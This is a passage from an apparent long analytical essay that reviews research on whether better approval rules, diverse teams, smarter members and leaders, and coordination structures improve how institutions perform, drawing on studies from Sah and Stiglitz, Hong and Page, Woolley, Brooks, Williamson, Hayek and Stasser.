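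If a bad project loses five times what a good one earns, changing the approval rule becomes more valuable than training the reviewers. An institution that lets either reviewer approve a project gains 88 by training them to make half as many errors, and 128 by requiring both to approve. Changing the rule probably costs less, too. Once both must approve, training still adds another 32. The rule matters less as the reviewers improve. Switching gains 128 with the weaker reviewers, 72 with the better ones and only about 8 with reviewers who are right 99 per cent of the time.

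So structure and ability partly substitute for each other, as they did for Simon's watchmakers. But the right rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and people who disagree about that will disagree about the rule, however able the reviewers are. Both rules also need reviewers whose mistakes are independent. If two reviewers are each 80 per cent accurate but always agree, either rule lets through 80 good projects and 20 bad ones, the same as a single reviewer would.

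In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees, and asked how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. In the example, adding a third reviewer and deciding by majority vote would reduce the number of mistakes from 40 to about 21 without making anyone more accurate, which is nearly as good as training the original two. But a committee takes more work. When two reviewers must both approve, the second sees only what the first has passed, so 200 projects need 300 reviews, whereas a committee of three that reads everything needs 600. Sah and Stiglitz weigh the cost of further review against its gains. If machines made reviews very cheap, their framework would favour more reviewing, but only as long as the additional reviewers made different mistakes from the first ones.

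### Does diversity beat ability?

If members who think alike add little, an institution might do better to choose a varied team than the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) made this case with a computer simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They used "diverse" to mean that people differ in how they represent a problem and search for solutions. These differences need not follow from differences in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

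The simulation arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gives each a random score. Each solver has a list of three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5. It checks the score 12 places ahead and moves there if that score is higher, then tries 4, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher score. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, until no solver can improve the solution.

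*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with step lengths from 1 to 12 and scores from 1 to 100. Across 1,000 rings, teams of nine randomly chosen solvers scored 94.82 on average, and teams of the nine best individual solvers scored 92.53. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time, but its average advantage was only about 2 per cent.

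The winning solvers on any one ring are nearly identical. On the first ring that Grim and colleagues list, all nine use steps of 4 and 12, and together they use only five different step lengths. Nine solvers chosen at random would have about eleven of the twelve possible lengths. A team stops only where none of its steps brings an improvement, so the random team has more ways to continue.

Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes stops short of the best solution, that for each solution except the best there is at least one solver who can move on from it, and that a single solver has the highest average score. It also assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers *N* and *N*<sub>1</sub> such that *N*<sub>1</sub> solvers drawn at random do better together than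 the best *N*<sub>1</sub> from a separate draw of *N*.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. The last three columns show where each solver goes from each solution.

| Solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
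| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points, while each of the other solvers averages 0.69. Starting from a, it reaches b and stops, and a thousand copies of it would stop there too. If solver 2 joins, solver 2 moves the team from b to c, and solver 1 then moves the team to d. Together they reach the best solution from every starting point.

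### Thompson's objection

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It can fail when two solutions have the same value, because one solver may move the team from the first to the second and another may move it back, so the team never reaches the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, which then compares a group containing every solver with a group of copies of the best one. But the assumptions imply almost directly that the first group always finds the best solution and the second sometimes fails.

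Thompson illustrates the role of copies with a die whose six faces represent six solvers. A team chosen by fifty throws almost certainly includes all six. Another 10,000 throws produce so many copies of the best solver that the "best fifty" are all copies of it. Page had suggested that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants should keep the theorem in mind, but an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant. People also work together differently from copies of an algorithm. Ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would.

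This part of Thompson's objection is weaker for AI agents, because firms can copy them. But the theorem requires that copies add nothing to one another, and copies of a language model usually give somewhat different answers from run to run. Romaniega notes that the result can fail if copies are allowed to divide the work, or if a solver improves its answer with more time.

Thompson argued that the simulation doesn't support the theorem either, because it breaks the theorem's assumptions. There are usually solutions short of the best that no solver can improve on. She also attributed the random teams' success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But her measure of diversity, taken from Hong and Page, counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different. Solvers using those lists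 get stuck at exactly the same places, so her test is weak evidence about teams whose members differ in useful ways.

### What survives

Kuehn replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but accepts that her point about randomness is important. Grim and colleagues think the tie problem is easy to fix and treat the simulation as the main evidence. They also report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

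Thompson is largely right about the theorem, which follows quickly from its assumptions and offers almost no guidance on hiring. But Romaniega goes too far in claiming that a team in the four-solution example must include solver 1, the best solver, to outperform it. Solvers 2 and 3 are each weaker but have different weaknesses. Together they reach at least c from every starting point, so they average 0.81, against 0.75 for any number of copies of solver 1.

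Grim and colleagues point out a more serious problem with the simulation. Because its scores are random, a solver that does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next, so its "best" solvers are just lucky. By contrast, someone who is good at judging the fuel economy of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring scores similar, so that skill carried over between problems, teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams. The result also depended on how the team worked together and how many methods were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which re-examined Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models cannot reliably show when.

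Other research suggests that the task matters a good deal. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability more when they face hard technical problems. This fits the formula for averages, in which different errors cancel out. A hard proof usually needs someone who can find the next step. It also matters whether members can recognise a better answer. Hong and Page's solvers all see the same scores and never reject an improvement. The experiment in *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate.

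Hong and Page's work therefore supports a modest but useful claim that a member's value to a group depends on what the others can already do, so the best team need not consist of the best individuals. The theorem does not rule out large gains from greater ability, because it assumes that every solver sometimes fails. A solver able to check all 2,000 solutions in the simulation would, as Thompson points out, always find the best one, so it would not need a team.

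## Do smarter members and leaders make institutions perform better?

In a model, researchers can choose how able a group's members are, but with real groups they have to rely on existing differences in ability between people. They usually give each member an intelligence test, average the scores, and check whether groups with higher averages do better at some task.

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, took this approach between 2001 and 2007. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combine them in *g versus c* and report a correlation of 0.28 between members' average score and the group's performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, the group with the higher average does better in about 59 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Members' intelligence therefore helps, but much else matters too.

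The average may also be the wrong summary of a group. Three people who score 114, 115 and 116 have the same average as three who score 100, 115 and 130. The second group would probably do better at a hard proof, while the first would probably do better at work where the weakest member holds everyone back.

### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010).

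Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. In the first experiment, 40 groups of three thought up uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, discussed moral problems, planned a shopping trip and typed out a difficult text. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in their scores. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*.

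Surprisingly, *c* correlated only weakly with members' intelligence, at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest individual score. When the 40 groups then played draughts against a computer, their results correlated 0.52 with *c* but only 0.18 with members' average intelligence. Groups had a higher *c* if their members spoke about equally often and were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also did better, apparently because women scored higher on the eyes test. If these findings are right, an institution might gain more by improving how its members work together than by recruiting smarter ones.

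Critics have challenged the finding on two grounds. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three experiments, with 26, 40 and 40 groups. They also found a general factor, but members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Equal speaking, skill at reading emotions and the proportion of women made no detectable difference. They argue that *c* is little more than the members' own intelligence.

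Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that a general factor exists. They reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and found that performance on some tasks was barely or even negatively related to performance on others. In their simulations, hardly any common variation remained after they accounted for individual members' abilities. Rowe and colleagues think this goes too far. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks they examined, 163 were positive, and they point out that parts of ordinary intelligence tests also sometimes correlate weakly or negatively.

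The two criticisms don't fit together very well, since group performance is mostly general according to one and mostly specific to the task according to the other. But according to both, Woolley and colleagues had not shown that groups have an intelligence separate from their members'.

The replication record is worrying. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples with 1,359 groups in all. Every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators reproduced the factor, while independent teams always failed, at least in part. The independent teams often used different tasks, so their failures do not prove that the original results were wrong. Still, this pattern would be odd if the factor were as robust as *g*.

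Rowe and colleagues then asked what predicts performance on tasks outside the test battery, such as student projects, a building design and the video game *League of Legends*. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated 0.26 with performance, but all but one of the samples came from Woolley's collaborators. Only five samples, with 366 groups, allowed a comparison with members' average intelligence, which correlated 0.06 with performance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.20).

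Rowe and colleagues recommend that employers and schools keep using individual intelligence tests until better evidence for *c* appears. They do not conclude from the figure of 0.06 that smarter members hardly help, though it would mean that if taken at face value.

Woolley's side has since produced a much larger data set. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the group collaborated predicted *c* best, followed by members' skill and then group composition. However, all 22 studies were the team's own and used its own online tests, and only about half had been published. The ranking should also be read with care, because researchers can observe collaboration only once a group is at work, which puts it closer to the result than a test taken beforehand, and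 because able members may collaborate better partly because they are able.

In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) attempted an independent replication with 85 Australian students in 29 groups. Two factors described the groups' scores better than one. The first covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory, and the second covered vocabulary. None of Woolley's three predictors had a significant effect. Neither the group tests nor members' intelligence predicted how well a group chose equipment for surviving on the moon. Both predicted marks for group assignments among the 30 students who later shared them, with correlations of 0.47 for the group tests and 0.40 for individual intelligence.

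The study adds less than it seems to. Its 29 groups appear to be the same ones the 2021 review had already counted from Rowe's doctoral thesis. Its two-factor model fitted the data better than the other three models tested, but still poorly by the usual standards. Students may also have been more likely to share their marks if they were proud of them.

### Why the results conflict

Small samples explain much of the disagreement between studies. Suppose the true correlation between members' intelligence and group performance is 0.28, and many researchers each study 40 groups. By chance alone, 95 per cent of their results would fall between about −0.03 and 0.54, so one team could honestly report no relationship while another reported a strong one.

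A researcher needs nearly 100 groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, and only four of the 19 samples in the 2021 review had enough. The replication by Rowe, Hattie and Munro was far too small. They had planned for at least 26 groups, which would be enough only if the true correlation were as high as the 0.52 that Woolley and colleagues reported for draughts.

Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because the pooled estimate of 0.06 has an upper limit of 0.20, still below 0.28. A narrow range of ability may account for some of the gap. In the general population, intelligence scores have a standard deviation of 15. When researchers form groups of three at random, high and low scorers partly cancel out, so the groups' averages have a standard deviation of only 8.7. If everyone attends the same selective university and individual scores have a standard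 deviation of 10, the figure drops to 5.8. Other influences, such as whether the members like one another, still vary as much, so ability explains less of the difference in performance between groups.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the true correlation is *r* and the spread of ability in the sample is a fraction *u* of the normal spread, the researcher should expect to see

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup> + *u*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sup>2</sup>).

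With *r* = 0.28 and *u* = 0.5, *r*′ is 0.14, which is well within the interval that Rowe and colleagues found. A test that is too easy to separate the best people from the good ones also lowers the correlation. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both problems affected the studies they reviewed.

However, researchers can overuse range restriction as an explanation. Rowe and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.65 for the correlation between individuals' intelligence and their performance at work, which relies heavily on corrections for range restriction. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers had corrected for more restriction than their data justified, and estimate the correlation at 0.31.

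Another problem is that most of these studies gave individuals one kind of test and groups another. A person's score on visual puzzles may well be a poor predictor of how fast her group types. The relationship is much stronger when the tests match. In the Australian replication, members' average intelligence correlated 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, which were also part of the individual test.

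*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with 105 pairs of students, using only tasks with one correct answer. Each student solved half of a set of visual puzzles alone. Each pair then solved the other half together, along with arithmetic trick questions and problems about choosing a product to suit a customer. Members' average intelligence correlated 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence. Members' confidence and their ability to recognise emotions also predicted collective intelligence after the researchers controlled for members' intelligence. Equal speaking did not predict it, and the pairs who gained most from working together shared the talking less equally than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the member who knew more took the lead.

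An experiment can also avoid the problem of narrow ranges by choosing who goes into each group. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, first tested 1,200 people individually on a puzzle about assigning students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and some refused to live next to each other. The researchers then formed 197 groups of three, deliberately including many whose members were all skilled or all unskilled, and gave them new puzzles of the same type. They also varied how well members read emotions, how different their skills were and whether they approached the puzzle in the same way.

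Average skill predicted performance better than all the other factors combined. This result deserves more weight than most in this literature because Almaatouq and colleagues registered their plan in advance and tested their predictions on data they had not used to make them. But they used only one type of task, and they measured skill at this puzzle, so the result doesn't show whether general intelligence scores would have predicted performance as well.

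Groups of smarter people clearly do better on problems with a right answer, and the original claim that members' intelligence hardly matters looks wrong. Whether they also do better at negotiation, planning and other open-ended work is unsettled. Nearly all the evidence comes from small groups that worked together briefly, without competing for a budget or answering to a boss.

### Chief executives

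A leader's intelligence could matter more than a member's because a leader's choices affect everyone else's work. If so, we would expect large firms to look for exceptionally intelligent people to run them.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) tested this in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* with Swedish military records. For decades, Sweden gave nearly all its young men a cognitive test at about age 18, and a psychologist interviewed them to assess qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The researchers linked the results of more than a million men to their later careers.

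The men who went on to run large companies had done about as well on the cognitive test as men who became doctors, and about half a standard deviation better in the interview. Their median cognitive score was in the top 17 per cent of the population, which is well above average but not rare. When the researchers combined the cognitive score with the interview score and height, the future chief executives' median was in the top 5 per cent.

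Boards therefore do not simply pick the cleverest candidates. They may have learned that other qualities matter more above a certain level of intelligence, or they may choose badly. Many very clever people may also prefer other work. Data on who gets the job cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not measure whether firms with cleverer chief executives made better decisions.

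For *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?*, Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen (2012) obtained a consultancy's assessments of more than 300 candidates to run companies owned by private equity and venture capital funds. Companies later did better under candidates who had scored higher on "general ability". But this score combined some 30 ratings of traits ranging from analytical skill to persistence, so it was much broader than intelligence. The most promising companies may also have attracted the strongest candidates.

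Other researchers have asked how much difference chief executives make, whatever their qualities. They take profits from many firms over many years and estimate how much of the variation comes from the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive. Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that this method attributes the effects of luck to chief executives.

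Suppose firms' profits varied purely by chance, and each firm had three chief executives in fifteen years, each serving for five. Average profits would still differ between executives because some would happen to serve in better years. The standard method would attribute about 13 per cent of the variation in profits to chief executives, although none of them had any influence. Fitza calculated that chance could produce most of the effect found in earlier studies, which left only a few per cent of the variation for the executives themselves.

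Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance* with a multilevel model, which partly adjusts for the luck in each executive's average, and found a substantial effect. Fitza (2017) answered in *How Much Do CEOs Really Matter?* that most of the effect was still due to chance.

Fitza's warning about the older method is correct, but a small effect would not show that a chief executive's ability is unimportant, because the method measures only how much executives differ from one another. If every large firm hired an equally brilliant chief executive, chief executives would explain none of the variation in profits, even if a mediocre one would have ruined its firm.

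A better test is what happens when a chief executive is suddenly absent. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, followed Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalised. Profitability and investment fell, whereas the hospitalisation of other senior managers had no similar effect. Chief executives evidently do something that others can't immediately take over. The study doesn't show whether this is clever thinking, knowledge of the company or formal authority.

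Even if ability matters a great deal, it may differ very little among top executives. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, used a model in which the largest firms compete for the most talented executives. They used data on pay and firm size to infer how talent varies, since nobody can measure it directly. They calculated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, though that is $16 million for a company worth $100 billion.

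### Officials and heads of government

Public procurement gives a clearer measure of performance than profits do, because many offices buy the same things. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia. They compared the prices that different offices paid for the same narrowly defined products, such as pens.

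A low price might be due to a good official or a well-run organisation. The researchers could separate the two because many officials bought for several organisations and many organisations used several officials. If a hospital and a school both pay less when a particular official buys for them, she is probably the reason. If the hospital pays little whoever does the buying, the low price is due to how the hospital is run.

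Officials and organisations together explained 39 per cent of the variation in prices, and both contributed substantially. The differences between them are large for such routine work. Officials who paid less also did better on other measures of quality, so they were not simply buying worse goods or accepting late delivery. But Best and colleagues had no intelligence scores, and an effective official might be diligent, honest or well connected with suppliers rather than clever.

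They also found that a rule giving domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding improved results considerably when ineffective officials applied it, but brought no such gain when effective officials did. Similarly, in Sah and Stiglitz's framework, a better approval rule helped less once the reviewers improved.

Heads of government are too few for this kind of analysis, and voters may choose different leaders in good times and bad. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the second problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that growth did change, mainly in autocracies. The effects were much weaker in democracies, where parliaments and courts limit how far a leader's ability can help or harm the country.

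Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) used the same idea in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* They collected the education of more than 1,000 national leaders in office between 1875 and 2004. When leaders left office because of natural death or terminal illness, losing a highly educated leader was worse for growth than losing a less educated one. They concluded that educated leaders are good for growth.

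In *What Good Is a College Degree?*, however, Carnes and Lupu (2016) found that leaders with degrees performed no better than those without. They examined national leaders, members of the United States Congress and Brazilian mayors. Those with degrees did not preside over more prosperous countries, pass more bills or win re-election more often. Brazil's government chooses municipalities to audit by lottery, and the auditors found no less corruption where the mayor had a degree.

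Carnes and Lupu have more varied evidence, and their result is hard to dismiss because it holds across three quite different settings. Besley and colleagues have a better way of isolating cause, but it leaves them with few cases. Neither study is strong evidence about intelligence. In much of the world before 1950, a degree showed mainly that someone's parents had money. And politicians have had to win a long contest for office, so a leader without a degree may be unusually able in other ways.

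### Is there a threshold?

None of the studies above establishes that intelligence stops helping at some level. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer from Too Much of a Good Thing?* by Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) comes closest. They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to a score of about 120 and then fell.

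The peak was close to what Simonton had predicted in 1985. He argued that people follow a leader who is cleverer than they are, but not so clever that they find her hard to understand. He calculated that the ideal gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points. The peak should therefore move with the group. If the followers' average rose from 102 to 117, the best-rated leader would score about 135 instead of 120. A leader's ratings should therefore not fall if everyone in the organisation, including her, became more intelligent by the same amount.

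The ratings also describe how colleagues saw their managers, and Antonakis et al. did not compare the managers' decisions or their teams' results. The ratings are still relevant, because a manager whom people find hard to follow may well get less done. But she may also be right about things her colleagues have misunderstood, and they would be unlikely to give her credit for it. The downward slope also depends on the minority of managers who scored well above 120.

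Extra intelligence may help a group less when the group already has plenty. According to Rowe and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Suzanne Bell found that intelligence was more closely related to performance in groups with lower average scores than in groups with higher ones. But this could equally be because the tasks were too easy for the best groups or because their scores were too similar.

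The most direct search for a threshold concerns individuals. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used four long-running surveys that had tested 48,558 young people in Britain and the United States and followed them into later life. For dozens of outcomes in education, work, health and social life, it compared how well a straight line and a curve fit the data. If there were a threshold, a curve that rises and then flattens should fit clearly better.

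Brown and colleagues found no level beyond which higher ability stopped helping and no sign that it did harm. The relationship between ability and outcomes was almost always close to a straight line. On average, allowing for a curve explained only another 0.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the few larger departures did not recur from one survey to the next.

*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reviewed research that followed American children who had tested in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability by age 13. Even within this group, those with the highest scores were more likely than those with the lowest to earn doctorates, publish scientific papers and obtain patents.

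*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to contradict this. It compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on conscription tests with their later wages. Better-paid men had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year, but above that the scores levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

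The two findings can both be true, because Brown and colleagues examined how people fare as their ability increases, while the Swedish team examined how able people are as their income increases. Suppose that every extra point of ability raises a man's expected wage by the same amount, but that a few men also have enormous luck, such as inheriting a firm. Those few will have the highest incomes whatever their ability, so average ability will level off at the top even though more ability still raises every man's expected wage. The plateau is therefore good evidence that very high pay does not identify the cleverest people, but much weaker evidence that extra ability stops raising pay.

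Even if individuals' success rose linearly with intelligence, that would not show that smarter members make institutions perform better, because people often gain at one another's expense. If ten analysts compete for one promotion, the most intelligent is the most likely to get it. Raising all ten analysts' IQs by 15 points would not create another promotion, and it might or might not improve the firm's decisions. Health and patents depend less on this kind of competition than income and job titles do, so they are better evidence that ability produces benefits rather than only affecting who gets them.

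### Beyond the human range

Few people score high enough to reveal a threshold near the top of the human range. A representative sample of 48,558 people should include about 1,100 who score above 130 and only about 66 who score above 145. Many tests also cannot reliably rank people who score that high. If returns began to fall off at 150, even a survey of this size would probably not show it.

An intelligence score is a position in a ranking, so the scale stops being meaningful above the human range. A score of 145 means that about one person in 740 does as well or better, not that the person thinks 45 per cent more, or better, than someone who scores 100. A score of 200 would be so rare that one would not expect to find it in anyone now alive. Extending a straight line from human data to a machine with a "score" of 300 would have no clear meaning.

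The people in these studies also share limits that high scores barely change. Even the smartest of them reads perhaps a few times faster than average, needs sleep and can attend only one meeting at a time. Machines may not have these limits, so they might improve decisions in ways that comparisons between people can't reveal. They might also run into obstacles that people never reach.

Researchers have compared individuals, small groups and leaders, but nobody has observed a ministry or a large company in which every member was far cleverer than people are now. Studies that vary one person at a time could understate what such an institution would gain. In the committee of three discussed earlier, an infallible expert helped only a little because her colleagues could still outvote her, but if they were infallible too, the committee would never be wrong.

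## Why does coordination limit what clever members can achieve together?

The infallible committee had a single question, which any member could have answered alone. In most institutional work, members do separate parts of a job and know separate things, so they spend much of their time telling one another what they have done and learned. Even a brilliant engineer will design the wrong bracket if a colleague has changed the wing and nobody has told her.

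### Too many conversations

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, explained why adding people to a project often fails to speed it up. He had managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that occupied more than 1,000 people at its peak. Planners measured such projects in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks accepted this for picking cotton, where workers hardly need to talk, but not for programming, where each part has to fit the others. If every worker must coordinate separately with every other, *n* workers form

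*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Three people form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and a thousand form 499,500.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how coordination limits output. If each member of a team works 40 hours a week and must spend one of them with each colleague, a team of *n* has *n*(41 − *n*) hours left for the work itself. This total peaks at 420 hours, with 20 or 21 members, and falls to zero with 41. At the peak, the team gets as much done as ten and a half people who never have to meet.

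If every member learns to work twice as fast but still needs an hour with each colleague, the team's output doubles and its best size stays at 20 or 21. If members instead work at the old speed but need only half an hour with each colleague, the best size rises to 40 or 41 and output almost doubles.

New members also need training, "however competent" they are, as Brooks put it. In one of his examples, three programmers are expected to finish a job in four months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months. Their manager adds two people to catch up. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two of the five work on the job that month. At the end of the third month, more than seven man-months of work remain, and the five people have one month left. They also have to divide the job again and test it for longer, so the product is as late as it would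 have been without the newcomers.

Brooks also considered the opposite remedy, a small team of excellent people. OS/360 had taken about 5,000 man-years. He imagined ten programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and generously assumed that needing less communication in a small team would make them seven times as productive again. The work would still have taken them about ten years, since 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10.

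Brooks concluded that large systems need many people. But by the same calculation, the ten programmers would finish in three years if they were 24 times as productive as mediocre ones, rather than seven times. Very able members can therefore help both by doing more work and by making a large team unnecessary.

The number of pairs is only an upper limit on the conversations a group needs. Wu, Liang and Hu make this point about AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). In their tests, agents processed the least text per agent in groups of about eight. An institution can avoid most conversations by dividing its members into teams. Suppose 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, the team leaders meet in ten groups of ten, and the heads of those groups meet together. Then 4,995 pairs need to talk instead of 499,500.

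Shared standards can save even more. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that if AI agents all connect through one standard protocol, the cost of connecting them grows only in proportion to their number. Someone still has to check the agents' work, and that cost grows with how much they do.

### Messages that change on the way

Teams reduce the number of conversations but lengthen the route some messages take. In the firm of 1,000, news from one worker may pass through his team leader, two group heads and another team leader before it reaches a worker on another team. Each of these four people may leave out or misunderstand part of the news.

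The economist Oliver Williamson thought such losses explain why firms do not grow indefinitely. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 hand-offs between top and bottom, so the workers carry out a fraction *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of what the chief executive intends.

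If every manager supervises ten people, a firm with five levels can have 10,000 workers at the bottom. If each hand-off preserves 90 per cent of what is passed on, four hand-offs preserve 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 per cent. A fifth hand-off would reduce this to 59 per cent.

Williamson stressed that control weakens even when everyone shares the same goals. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). Eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drew a recognisable cat.

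A larger firm still produces more in Williamson's model. With *a* at 0.9, each new level multiplies the number of workers by ten and output by nine. But output per worker falls by a tenth with each level, and the firm must pay the additional managers, so beyond some number of levels it loses money by growing.

Small improvements in control raise this limit a lot. If each hand-off preserved 95 per cent instead of 90, eight hand-offs would preserve as much as four do now. The firm could then control 100 million workers as well as it now controls 10,000.

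More intelligent managers would probably lose less, because they would notice when an order made no sense and ask about it. A simple procedure, such as repeating each instruction back to whoever gave it, could achieve much the same. Williamson's formula assumes that nobody corrects a mistake once it has entered the chain. If repeating instructions catches nine mistakes in ten, each hand-off preserves 99 per cent and four preserve 96 per cent.

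In a computer simulation, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn made a boss so intelligent that only a lack of information could make her orders worse. Her subordinate was honest and obedient, but every message between them lost a little information. When the boss knew less, she asked worse questions and learned even less the next time. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, her control suddenly collapsed and never recovered.

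They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, which goes well beyond their evidence. In an earlier version of the simulation, the subordinate's answers got worse only in proportion to the boss's questions, and control never collapsed. It collapsed only after they made the answers get worse faster than the questions. Still, the simulation is a useful reminder that even the most intelligent leader can reason only from the information that reaches her.

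### Knowledge that nobody passes on

Some knowledge never enters the chain. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper may make his living by knowing which freighters are about to sail half empty. Such facts are too specific and change too quickly for a central office to collect them all as statistics.

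Hayek, arguing against central planning, thought that prices offered a way around the problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without needing to know why. Departments of the same firm or agency rarely trade with one another at market prices, so their head office depends on reports. A more intelligent head office could read more reports and learn more from each, but it could not deduce that a particular ship had room if nobody had reported it.

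People also know things they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. We can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. An experienced inspector may sense that something is wrong with a factory before she can point to any evidence. Neither Hayek nor Polanyi measured how much institutions lose in these ways.

But psychologists have measured a related failure, in which members could easily share what they know but don't. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. Taken together, the facts favoured one candidate. 83 per cent of groups chose this candidate when every member had all the facts. Fewer than a quarter did when the researchers spread the candidate's strengths among the members,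 so that nobody saw more than a few. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile.

In a simplified version, candidate A has eight strengths, and each of four members knows a different two of them. Candidate B has four strengths, and everyone knows all four. Each member knows two of A's strengths and four of B's, so each reasonably prefers B. They can discover their mistake only by sharing what they know.

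Stasser and Titus later pointed out that, by chance alone, a fact is more likely to come up if several people know it. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact known to one person comes up 30 per cent of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76 per cent. After the discussion, a member knows her own two points for A and has heard, on average, 1.8 of the other six. She counts 3.8 points for A against four for B, so she still prefers B. If each member had a 60 per cent chance of mentioning a fact, she would count 5.6 against four and change her mind.

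*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. In a hidden profile, members must combine facts that they hold separately to identify the best option. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

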